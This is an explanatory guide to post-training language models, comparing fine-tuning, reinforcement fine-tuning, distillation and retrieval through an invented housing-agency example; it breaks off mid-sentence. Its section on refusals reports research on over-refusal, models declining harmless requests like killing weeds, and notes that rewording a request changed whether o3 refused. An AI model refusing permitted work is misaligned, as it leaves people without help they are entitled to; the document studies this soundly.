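# Post-training: adapting foundation models by fine-tuning, reinforcement, distillation and retrieval

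## What post-training changes in a model

Post-training is any training that shapes how a language model behaves after its first, general training. It turns a program that continues text into one that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. The companies that build large models do most of this work before release, and organisations that adopt the models often train them further for a particular job.

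A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are chunks about the size of a word or part of one. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it and runs the model again until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers that training adjusts and that don't change in ordinary use. The Xiaomi model in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) has 309 billion weights.

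Pretraining is the first and by far the largest round of adjustment to a model's weights. The model predicts the next token of a real passage, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more probable, and the process repeats over web pages, books and code. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, puts the usual amount of training data at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more; MiMo-V2-Flash used 27 trillion. The result is a foundation model, a large model trained broadly enough that people can adapt it to many tasks.

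Researchers write such a model as π(y|x), the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x. Because the model writes one token at a time, the probability of a whole answer is a product, which Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, write as

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where y_t is the token at position t, y_{<t} is everything the model has written before it, and T is the length of the answer. So a model has no single answer to a question. It has a spread of possible answers, and training moves probability from some to others. Small moves can matter a good deal, since each token becomes part of the context for the next. An answer that opens with "I'm sorry, but" will probably end as a refusal.

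### From text predictor to assistant

Lambert shows the difference with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The pretrained Llama 3.1 405B gives the name, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, as if filling out a list. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built from the same pretrained weights, names George W. Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

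A pretrained model that fails to follow instructions is still doing what pretraining rewards. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that GPT-3, OpenAI's large model at the time, was trained to predict the next token on a web page, which is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. If a housing agency gave a purely pretrained model a tenant's email about a broken boiler and wanted a draft reply, the model might well continue the complaint instead.

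More pretraining doesn't fix this by itself. Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 on human demonstrations and rankings. Raters preferred the answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (here, weights) to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, the trained models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

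*LIMA*, a 2023 paper that Lambert quotes, held that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training mostly teaches it which format to use. Lambert largely agrees. In his version, the elicitation theory, pretraining limits how capable the model can become, and post-training aims to reach that limit. The theory fits the GPT-3 result well, but it fits *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) less well. For that paper, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, rewarding correct final answers and a set format. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the model's written reasoning grew steadily longer. Lambert treats it as an open question whether reinforcement learning on this scale draws out existing abilities or teaches new ones.

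### Where refusals come from

A model trained only to be helpful may also comply with harmful requests. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found that popular open models trained to follow general instructions sometimes answered plainly malicious requests. They then trained models on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus between 100 and 2,000 examples of safe responses, most of them refusals. A few hundred of these examples, about 3% of the mix, made the models substantially safer with no significant loss on standard benchmarks. Too many made the models refuse harmless questions that looked dangerous, such as how to kill weeds.

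*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) examines what models learn from safety training. Kim and Kim fine-tuned pretrained models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. Most of the safety examples paired a stock apology with an explanation. Llama-3.1-8B then complied with only 2% of the requests in each of two harmful test sets, but it also complied with only 39% and 41% of the requests in two harmless sets with similar wording. When Kim and Kim deleted the apologies and kept the explanations, compliance with the harmless requests rose to 71% and 60%. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one set but rose to 6% on the other.

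The model had probably learned to associate the stock apology with particular words. In a further test, Kim and Kim attached the apology only to training examples containing the word "shoot", and compliance with harmless "shoot" questions fell from 88% to 72%. The same effect could lead a model to refuse a tenant who asks how to kill mould.

OpenAI found a related weakness at much larger scale. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company's models up to o3 learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on the intent the request suggested. When asked in dry technical language for the electrical details of igniting a pyrotechnic charge, o3 gave them in full, but it refused when the same request was worded slightly more suspiciously.

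For GPT-5 the company moved the judgement from the request to the answer. A reasoning model first writes answers with the safety policy in front of it. Developers then train on those answers with the policy removed from the prompt, so that the model learns to reason from the policy without seeing it. Reinforcement learning follows, with the reward

$$r = h \cdot s$$

where h scores helpfulness and s scores safety, each between 0 and 1. A seriously harmful answer earns nothing however useful it is, and a curt refusal earns little. In a comparison of two otherwise matched models, the one with this training was safer on requests that could serve good or bad ends, and about as safe on openly malicious ones.

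Post-training encodes refusal in the same weights as the model's other behavior, not in a separate safety component. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three training methods on three models and found that the choice of method changes how the model computes refusal. No method spread refusal beyond a few fragile components while also preserving general ability and keeping refusal correctable by small edits.

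### Four ways to adapt a model

The housing agency will begin with a model that somebody else has built, called the starting model. Whatever it ends up using is the adapted model. The agency could collect good letters written by its staff and train the model to reproduce them, which is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT), the model writes drafts, a grader (a program or another model) scores them, and training makes the high-scoring drafts more likely. Distillation trains a student model, often a smaller one, on the outputs or token probabilities of a teacher model. In retrieval augmentation (RAG), software finds the relevant repair policy when a question arrives and places it in the prompt, without any training.

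| Method | What supplies the signal | What changes | What the model learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers | Weights | Answers from another source |
| Reinforcement fine-tuning | A grader's scores | Weights | Its own answers |
| Distillation | A teacher model | Weights | The teacher's answers, or the teacher's probabilities on the student's own answers |
| Retrieval augmentation | Documents | Prompt | Nothing lasting; the documents inform one answer |

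The last column distinguishes off-policy from on-policy training, a distinction around which Zhao and colleagues organise their survey of the field. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for π.) Training is off-policy when it uses text from another source, such as a human expert, a teacher or an old version of the model. It is on-policy when it uses text that the model in training has just written. Off-policy text can show a model behaviour it would almost never produce by itself, while on-policy text lets training correct the mistakes the model makes.

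Suppose the agency's model sometimes opens a reply about damp by thanking the tenant for a rent payment. Staff have never opened a letter that way, so their letters contain no example of how to recover from it. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem, which is that a model that learns by imitation drifts into situations its examples never covered, and its errors compound. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the same reason for not relying on teacher-written answers when combining several models into one.

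### Measuring how far a model has moved

The usual measure of the gap between an adapted model π and its starting model π₀ is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For a given prompt x,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)\right]$$

The KL divergence of the adapted model from the original can be estimated by sampling answers from the adapted model, subtracting each answer's log probability under the original model from its log probability under the adapted one, and averaging the differences. The divergence is zero when the two models' distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Reinforcement learning often subtracts a multiple of it from the reward, which discourages the model from moving far from the original. Researchers also use it to study how much a model forgets.

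Swapping the two models changes the divergence, so it isn't a true distance, though people often call it one. Suppose the agency's starting model opens half its replies with an apology and half with a question about access to the flat. After training, 99% open with the question. The divergence over these two openings, in natural logarithms, is 0.64 with the adapted model first and 1.61 with the starting model first. Each figure is an average over the replies of the model named first. The adapted model hardly ever apologises, so the lost apologies barely affect the first figure, but apologies make up half the replies averaged in the second.

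A reported KL figure therefore means little without its direction. Laboratories use different directions for distillation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) puts the student first, commonly called reverse KL, and *Micius-Flash* (2026) puts the teacher first, called forward KL.

### How laboratories order the stages

Ouyang and colleagues set the early pattern in 2022 with InstructGPT, their trained versions of GPT-3. Contractors wrote example answers, which the team used for SFT on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked competing answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts which answer people would prefer. Finally, the team applied reinforcement learning against the reward model on 31,000 prompts. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

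Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a related method that needs less compute, trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Lambert, who has used it on several models, estimates that it gets about 80% or more of the final performance.

By 2024 the open recipes had grown much larger. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) began with SFT on 939,344 prompts, roughly 12% of which concerned safety or requests the model should decline. It then used DPO, followed by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

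They also published scores after each stage. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the overall average rose from 60.6 after SFT to 64.7 after DPO and 65.1 at the end. Its average over six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 87.2 to 85.5, even though the DPO stage also used safety prompts. The 70-billion-parameter model shows the same decline, while the 405-billion-parameter model lost only a point. Because safety scores can fall in later stages, a model needs to be tested again after each one.

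In 2025, DeepSeek-R1 made reinforcement learning the central part of post-training. An experiment that skipped SFT had produced a model that reasoned well, but its answers were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the full model, DeepSeek started with SFT on thousands of readable examples and then ran reinforcement learning. Next it sampled many answers, kept the best and used them in another round of SFT, which had about 800,000 samples according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). A second stage of reinforcement learning added reward models for helpfulness and safety.

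The 2026 recipes tend to train separate specialist models and then merge them into one. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces this pattern to MiMo-V2-Flash, whose developers trained specialists in areas such as coding, mathematics and safety, then merged them by distillation on text the student model generated. DeepSeek-V4 merges more than ten specialists and Solar Open 2 merges twelve, while the model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has two, one for multi-step tasks with tools and one for alignment.

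According to Lambert and Timbers, developers follow this pattern because training every skill in one reinforcement learning run eventually makes some skills worse as others improve, and because separate teams can build specialists in parallel. GLM-5 is an exception that, by their account, goes through reasoning, agentic and general reinforcement learning one after another. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) also departs from the pattern, placing distillation before reinforcement learning instead of at the end.

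Most models that an organisation like the housing agency would pick as the starting point for an assistant have already been through SFT and some form of preference training, whether RLHF, DPO or a method derived from them, though some developers also publish the purely pretrained version. Their polite tone and their refusals come from those stages. Any fine-tuning the agency does is one more stage, and its training data of a few thousand letters about boilers and rent may not contain any refusals.

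## Choosing between prompting, retrieval and training

The right method for the housing agency, an invented example, depends on its details. The agency gets about 1,000 emails a month from tenants and has kept 4,000 past replies, most of them good. Its rules fill 900 pages, and it revises them every month. Many tenants ask whether they qualify for a rent reduction. Staff work that out from income, household size and rent, so the answer is either right or wrong. An employee reads every draft before it goes out.

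Retrieval suits rules that change every month, since staff can replace the documents. SFT suits the form and tone of a letter, which hardly change and which the 4,000 replies show. A grader can check the rent-reduction sums, so RFT can train the model to do them. Distillation is for an assistant that already works but costs too much to run.

The old replies contain many outdated rules. A letter from two years ago may quote an income limit that has since risen, and SFT would train the model to reproduce that limit along with the polite opening. An ordinary program can do the arithmetic if the model finds the right figures in the email, so RFT is worth considering only if the model keeps choosing the wrong figures or the wrong rule. Even then, the training prompts should include the rule in force, or the model may memorise limits that soon expire.

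### Why prompting comes first

Prompting changes what the model reads, such as its instructions, a few sample letters or a page of rules. It takes hours instead of weeks, anyone can reverse it, and it avoids the side effects of changing the weights. Microsoft (2026) advises RFT customers to test the model on 10 to 100 examples and get the best results they can from the system prompt (standing instructions that come before each request) before any training.

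The agency could write a prompt containing guidance on tone and five of its best letters, then test it on 100 real emails. For each email, an employee would paste in the relevant page of rules. That would be far too slow for daily use, but it would show whether the model only lacks information. If the drafts are right when the correct page is in the prompt, retrieval can supply what was missing. If they are still wrong, better search won't help. Prompting is enough when staff would send nearly all the drafts after light editing and the prompt can hold the few pages of rules they need.

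The agency's whole rulebook is a poor fit for a prompt. At 500 words a page, it is roughly 600,000 tokens long. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists a price of $2 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Sol. At that rate, sending the rulebook would cost $1.20 per email, but the rate applies only to prompts of up to 272,000 tokens. With caching, the provider reuses text it has already processed, and that text costs a tenth as much per token on later requests. That makes sending the whole rulebook defensible, but sending only the three relevant pages costs about half a cent and lets the employee check the draft against them.

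Prompting can also do more than it used to. Tessl, a software company, notes that in 2025 OpenAI was recommending fine-tuning to businesses as a way to tailor models. In 2026 OpenAI began to close its fine-tuning service, which Tessl attributes to newer models needing less fine-tuning.

### Adding knowledge by retrieval or by fine-tuning

An alternative to searching the 900 pages is to train the model on them. Ovadia and three colleagues compared the two approaches in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023) and found that retrieval worked better than further training on the text, though training on several paraphrases of the same material helped. *How To Train Your World Model* (2026) describes "widespread agreement" that retrieval is the more effective way to add knowledge, especially specialised knowledge, but adds that neither method is strictly superior.

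A larger test comes from Xu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *RING*. They collected about 170,000 news documents from June and July 2025, after the training data of their starting model, Qwen3-8B, had ended. The model therefore couldn't already know most of the answers to their 10,000 questions. The results for the English version were:

| Method | Correct answers | Seconds before the answer starts |
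|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 6.75% | 0.30 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 21.37% | 0.34 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 26.92% | 0.39 |
| Retrieval, one document | 33.83% | 1.81 |
| Retrieval, best three of ten after a second ranking | 39.51% | 4.05 |

LoRA freezes the model's weights and trains small added matrices. Xu and colleagues were promoting an alternative to retrieval, so they had no motive to overstate how well retrieval works. Even the best retrieval set-up answered three in five questions wrong, though finding one story among 170,000 is much harder than finding a page in a 900-page rulebook. The delay would matter in a live chat, but very little for a letter that waits for an employee to read it.

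A second experiment matters more for the agency. Xu and colleagues added documents in batches and trained only on the new ones each time. By 100,000 documents, the accuracy of full fine-tuning had fallen from about 27% to about 12%, because each round damaged what the model had already learned. Mixing old documents into the new rounds made the drop smaller. An agency that retrained on every monthly revision would face the same problem. It would also need the model to drop rules that no longer apply, which the experiment didn't test.

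Their own method, RING, stores the documents in a separate trained part of the model and uses reinforcement learning to teach the model to recall them. It scored 35.08%, and with a larger starting model it beat every retrieval set-up on the English questions. But it needs more training whenever the documents change. Xu and colleagues also warn that it can distort what it has memorised, a serious flaw in a letter about someone's legal rights.

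One recent comparison seems to favour fine-tuning. For *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote more than 10,000 multiple-choice questions about events of 2024, each meant to require combining several facts. Guessing would score 25%. Mistral-7B, an older and smaller model, scored 27.6% without further training, 32.0% after training on the raw articles, 65.4% with retrieval and 81.3% after SFT on questions and answers.

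The last figure is less impressive than it looks because the training and test questions, though written by different models, were based on the same passages. SFT also added a component used only to pick one of the four options, so some of the gain may come from practice with the format. The 32.0% is the fairest match for training on the rulebook itself. To reproduce the better result, the agency would have to write questions and answers covering every rule, and do so again after each revision.

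Repetition can close part of the gap. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) describes training Llama-2-7B on 117 news articles and asking it 468 questions about them. Training on the articles as written helped only a little. With up to 40 rounds of rewriting added, in styles from childlike to dense and with questions and answers included, the model came close to matching retrieval of whole articles. But it tended to get worse at unrelated tasks as the training text grew. The paper cites *FineTuneBench* (2024), a test of commercial fine-tuning services, as further evidence that models learn only a limited amount of recent news from fine-tuning.

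In that study, Abonizio and colleagues also put retrieved news in front of unrelated test questions, and accuracy on those questions dropped more than it did with most of the training methods. The agency's software should therefore be able to skip retrieval when a tenant only writes to say thank you. Splitting the articles into short pieces also lowered the scores. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) notes that retrieval moves the reliability problem from the model to the search, and that a model given the wrong passage will faithfully quote it. Better search doesn't always fix this. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026), a study of 947 AI policy documents, found that it sometimes led to more confident errors when the collection held no answer.

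Fine-tuning may work better than retrieval for questions that depend on the overall meaning of a collection rather than on any one passage. In a small pilot on people's personal notes, *CRMA* (2026) found that a fine-tuned model with 1.1 billion parameters did better on questions requiring inference than a retrieval system that used a much stronger model to write its answers. That evidence is thin, and tenants mostly ask about particular rules, so retrieval is the clear choice for the agency's rulebook.

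### Where an organisation can still train a model

The agency can't fine-tune a model at OpenAI. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning service to organisations that had never used it. On 2 July it stopped new training jobs for customers who hadn't run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on 6 January 2027 it will stop them for everyone else.

Existing customers have few models left to fine-tune. In a forum thread titled *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one developer listed only GPT-4.1 variants for SFT and only o4-mini for RFT. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gave 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions. In November the page no longer listed o4-mini among upcoming shutdowns, and Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era* that older GPT-4 and o1 models on the same schedule had gone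 offline on 23 October. GPT-4.1 is due to shut down on 14 January 2027, so a customer who fine-tunes it at the start of that month will be able to use the result for less than two weeks.

Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its own cloud, is keeping some of them longer. It accepted new fine-tuning customers for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini until 31 March 2026 and plans to keep fine-tuned GPT-4o running until 31 March 2027. In April 2026 it was still making RFT on o4-mini available in more regions. An organisation starting now would gain little from these short extensions for old models.

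Open-weight models stay available for longer because their developers publish the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can download a model and train it, usually with LoRA, which cuts the number of weights to train by a factor of 100 to 1,000. An organisation without hardware or specialists can pay a hosting company to do the work. In February 2026 AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced RFT on its Bedrock service for two such models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. The customer supplies the prompts and the grader, so the agency could write a grader that checks its rent-reduction calculations.

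### When the starting model disappears

Fine-tuning adjusts one starting model, and the adjustments don't work with any other. When a provider withdraws the starting model, the customer loses the adapted model too. The customer keeps the training examples, the grader and the tests, but has to pay to train a replacement and check it for side effects.

This can happen quickly. OpenAI will shut down the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 in January, after 21 months. The original GPT-5 will have lasted 16 months. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but it gave three for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out that OpenAI has no newer model on which those customers could retrain. But OpenAI says some developers may be able to keep a model past its shutdown date by buying dedicated capacity.

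An assistant built on prompts and retrieval is easier to move, since the rules, the search software and the sample letters all carry over. The agency would switch to the replacement model, run its tests and adjust the prompt. This still takes work, because OpenAI's recommended replacement for GPT-4.1, GPT-6 Luna, reasons before it answers by default. Digital Matters warns that this can raise costs, slow replies and break older code. The agency should keep the tests in its own files, because OpenAI has also scheduled its testing platform to close on 30 November 2026.

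No provider can withdraw an open-weight model that the agency has downloaded, though a hosting company may stop running it. A newer model may eventually write better letters without fine-tuning than the agency's fine-tuned model does, and the agency will then have to decide whether to train again or go back to prompting.

### The steps in order

The agency should work through the steps below and stop as soon as the drafts are good enough. After each change, it should repeat the same test and look especially for anything that has got worse.

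1. Build the test. Set aside 100 past emails that will never enter the training data, and check the expected answers against the current rules. Include some emails that the assistant should decline to answer or pass to an employee.

2. Try prompting with a strong current model, a few good letters and the correct rules pasted in by hand. An agency with ten pages of stable rules could probably stop here.

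3. Add retrieval if the model needs more facts than the prompt can sensibly hold, or facts that change. With 900 pages revised monthly, this agency needs it from the start.

4. Give exact calculations to ordinary software. The model extracts the tenant's income, household size and rent, a program applies the current formula, and the model explains the result.

5. Consider SFT if the letters still have the wrong form or tone despite clear instructions and examples. The agency would use an open-weight model, and would first remove outdated rules from the 4,000 replies or pair each reply with the rules in force when staff wrote it.

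6. Consider RFT if the model still fails at something a grader can check, even with the right information in front of it. Misreading household income might qualify. A cold tone wouldn't, since Microsoft advises against using RFT for style.

7. Consider distillation if the assistant works but is too slow or expensive. Suppose each draft uses 5,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. At 12,000 emails a year, GPT-6 Sol would cost about $180 and GPT-6 Luna about $9. Even if reasoning made the output ten times longer, the Sol bill would be only $720, far too little to justify training a smaller model.

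## Supervised fine-tuning step by step

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict the next token, as pretraining does, but on a few thousand chosen answers instead of trillions of tokens of general text. For the housing agency, the prompts are tenants' emails and the answers are the replies its staff sent.

### Preparing the examples

Each training prompt should contain the kinds of information the assistant will receive in daily use. For the agency, that means the standing instructions, the tenant's email, the page of rules that retrieval would return, and any case details, such as an appointment date. If the training prompts leave out the rules, the model learns to write letters without using them.

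The next step is to clean the data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends correct answers, a range of tasks, a mix of short and long replies, and no overlap with the tests. The agency has set aside 100 emails for its final test, which leaves 3,900 replies. Suppose staff remove 400 that are duplicates, badly written or wrong under the rules at the time. They should also remove names, phone numbers and bank details, because a model can memorise them and repeat them to someone else.

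Of the 3,500 replies that remain, the agency trains on 3,200 and holds out 300 as a validation set to track progress during training. It should split them by household rather than by letter, because two letters about the same leak are nearly identical. If one lands in each set, the validation results will look better than they should.

Software then uses the model's chat template to turn each pair into a single text. The template adds markers that show where the instructions, the user's message and the assistant's answer begin and end. The agency has to keep the same template for training and daily use. Otherwise the model may keep writing past the end of its letter, or start writing the tenant's next email.

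### The loss on answer tokens

At each position in the letter, the model assigns a probability to the token that the employee actually wrote next. The loss, known as cross-entropy, is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

As before, x is the prompt and y_t is token t of an answer T tokens long.

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.693, 1.386 and 0.223. They add up to about 2.30, so the mean loss is about 0.77. The token with probability 0.25 accounts for more than half of the loss. As in pretraining, an algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss.

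The sum covers only the answer. The prompt still influences every prediction, but the model isn't trained to write it, since the agency doesn't want a model that writes complaints about boilers. Practitioners call this loss masking. The usual implementation, described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide*, labels every prompt token −100, a value the loss calculation skips. The marker that ends the answer should stay unmasked so that the model learns when to stop.

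The formula gives every answer token the same weight. A wrong income limit adds no more to the loss than an odd greeting with the same probability, so a model can have a low loss and still get the one important number in a letter wrong.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes them and learns a correction to each weight matrix W (a grid of weights that the model uses to transform its internal signals). The corrected matrix is

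$$W' = W + BA$$

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W is 4096 by 4096, it has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B is 4096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4096, so the adapter (the pair of small matrices) has 131,072 trainable weights, or 0.78% as many. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is at first identical to the starting model. In practice, software also multiplies BA by a constant α/r, where r is the rank and α is often 32.

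LoRA saves less arithmetic than one might expect from the 0.78% figure, because the signals still have to pass through W in both directions. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study by the American AI laboratory Thinking Machines, estimates that LoRA takes slightly over two thirds of the compute of full fine-tuning. The memory saving is much larger. Full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the model, while LoRA takes only slightly more than running it. One server can also hold many adapters for a single copy of the model, so the agency could have one adapter for repairs and another for rent.

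Thinking Machines compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning, tuning the learning rate for each. LoRA learned just as well as long as the adapter was large enough for the information in the data and covered all the layers, especially the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the weights. Adapters on only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, did worse even with the same number of trainable weights.

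The agency's 3,200 letters are well within the size limit. At 300 tokens each, they come to about a million tokens. Thinking Machines estimates that typical training text contains roughly one bit of information per token, and cites research suggesting that a network can store about two bits per weight. Even a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 3 million weights, which at that rate could store about 6 million bits.

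Later results are mostly consistent with this. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained nine models on four tasks from customers of their company, Baseten. Full fine-tuning had a validation loss at least as low as LoRA's in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's reduction in loss. LoRA did as well or better when a judge model scored the answers. Raising LoRA's rank helped up to about 64, though rank 32 was nearly as good.

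Full fine-tuning did clearly beat LoRA in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), which trained models to label prompts as safe or unsafe. With an encoder, a model that classifies text instead of writing it, ten of the 15 LoRA runs scored below the worst fully fine-tuned run. The learning rate, which the researchers had fixed in advance, explains part of the gap. LoRA scored 3.4 percentage points lower than it did at a better rate, while full fine-tuning lost only 0.2 points. Similarly, *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) found that plain LoRA and its many proposed improvements perform about equally well once each has a suitable learning rate.

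### Learning rate, epochs and when to stop

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. A model learns too little from the data if the rate is too low, and can end up worse than it began if the rate is too high. An epoch is one pass through the training examples, and the batch size is the number of examples used for each update. With 3,200 letters and a batch size of 16, the agency's model gets 200 updates per epoch.

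O'Neill and colleagues found that the best learning rate for every model from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters was about 0.001 with LoRA and about 0.00003 with full fine-tuning. LoRA's rate was therefore some 33 times higher, whereas Thinking Machines found a ratio of 10. Results barely change over a range of rates near the best one, which makes this disagreement less important. But three times the best LoRA rate made several of the larger models unstable, and the best LoRA rate in the prompt-labelling study was 0.00005, a twentieth of O'Neill's. The agency should therefore try three or four rates on its own letters, since each run takes little compute with so little data.

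O'Neill and colleagues trained models on 5,000 examples for one, two, four and eight epochs. The judge's scores for the task held steady or rose through all eight epochs, even though validation loss was lowest at about two epochs and then climbed in every case, because the models were memorising particular answers. The textbook rule, which is to stop when results on the held-out examples get worse, would have ended training after about two epochs.

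The stronger reason to stop at two epochs is that further training can hurt the model's performance outside the task. Scores on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows general instructions, fell as the epochs went on, in one case from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight. An agency that trained for eight epochs might get good letters but find that the model ignored a line added later to its instructions about a new emergency number.

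New examples help more than repeated ones. When O'Neill and colleagues doubled the number of examples from 5,000 to 10,000 and halved the number of passes, from two to one or from four to two, validation loss fell in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. Repetition can also mislead an organisation planning to use reinforcement learning after SFT. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that repeating fewer examples raised scores on mathematics tests straight after SFT, but those scores didn't reliably predict how much the model would gain from reinforcement learning.

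Validation loss is still good for comparing runs of the same model on the same data, where lower loss usually went with answers the judge rated higher. It is a poor way to choose between model families, because on some tasks Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of the same size but got lower marks from the judge. The agency should save a copy of the model at each epoch and choose among the copies by reading their drafts as well as comparing their loss. It shouldn't expect results as clean as O'Neill's, whose training answers had all been revised until they passed the customer's own evaluation.

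### Where the answers come from

The loss raises the probability of whatever answers are in the data. Li and Liu (2026) point out in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that the formula doesn't specify who wrote those answers or how. The limits of SFT are therefore largely the limits of its examples. If no letter in the agency's files asks a tenant for a missing income figure, more letters of the same kind won't teach the model to ask.

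A small set can go a long way. *LIMA* used only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, which according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide* can match 50,000 or more noisy ones. Clearer evidence comes from experiments that keep the questions fixed and change only who answers them. The AllSpark Team (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Context*, trained the same model on about 10,000 questions about long documents, with answers from three larger models. The results on CL-bench, a test of using information from a supplied document, were:

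| Source of the answers | Its own score | Score of the model trained on them |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 13.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 20.9 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 23.9 | 22.8 |
| Kimi-K3 | 27.0 | 19.7 |

Training on answers from the strongest source produced the weakest model. The model being trained was itself a Qwen model, so answers from a related model may have suited it better, though one experiment with three sources can't establish that.

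*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape LLM Alignment Quality* (2025) supports this reading. Across many models and datasets, low perplexity under the starting model was the best predictor of improvement, ahead of the length of the answers and their similarity in topic to the test. Low perplexity means that the model already assigned the text fairly high probability. Perplexity is e raised to the mean loss, so the three-token answer above has a perplexity of about 2.15.

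This may be because unlikely tokens add more to the loss. A token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6 to the sum, about twenty times as much as a token with probability 0.8. If an employee habitually writes "we are in receipt of yours of the 4th", much of the training goes into learning that phrase, though it gives the tenant no information. *RAFT* (2026) argues that forcing a model to fit answers far from its usual style causes abrupt changes in the weights, which overwrite what it learned earlier.

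Several groups therefore rewrite the answers before training. *Mind the Gap* (2025) first has the model try each mathematics problem. It keeps the correct solutions, has the model redo the wrong ones with guidance, and uses the expert's solution only if the second attempt fails. This method beat ordinary SFT on five mathematics benchmarks. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) trained a separate model to rewrite the answers. Training on the rewritten answers started from a lower loss, was more stable and caused less forgetting.

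But familiar wording isn't enough by itself. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) compared sources of training answers for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine numbers to reach a target. Training on GPT-4o's answers gave 62% accuracy, and training on the model's own correct first attempts gave only 55%. Answers from a copy of the model trained with reinforcement learning gave about 88%. Those answers were close to the model's own style, but they also came from a copy that solved 91% of the puzzles, so the experiment doesn't show how much each advantage contributed.

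If the model rewrites every letter in its own words, the training data also loses the house style that the agency wants SFT to teach. A sensible compromise is to give the model the original letter and a short list of features to keep, such as the opening, the order of points and the plain explanation of appeal rights, and let it reword the rest. An employee can then check that no fact has changed.

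### Invented answers after training on new facts

A letter may also contain facts that are new to the model. Researchers had long suspected that training on such facts teaches a model to make things up, and Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google model, thousands of factual questions, repeating each one many times with different sample questions in the prompt. If the model never answered correctly, they counted the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets containing different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

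The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped when validation results peaked, after 5 to 10 epochs, it had learned few of them and they did little harm. After 50 epochs it had learned them all, and its other answers were worse. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results:

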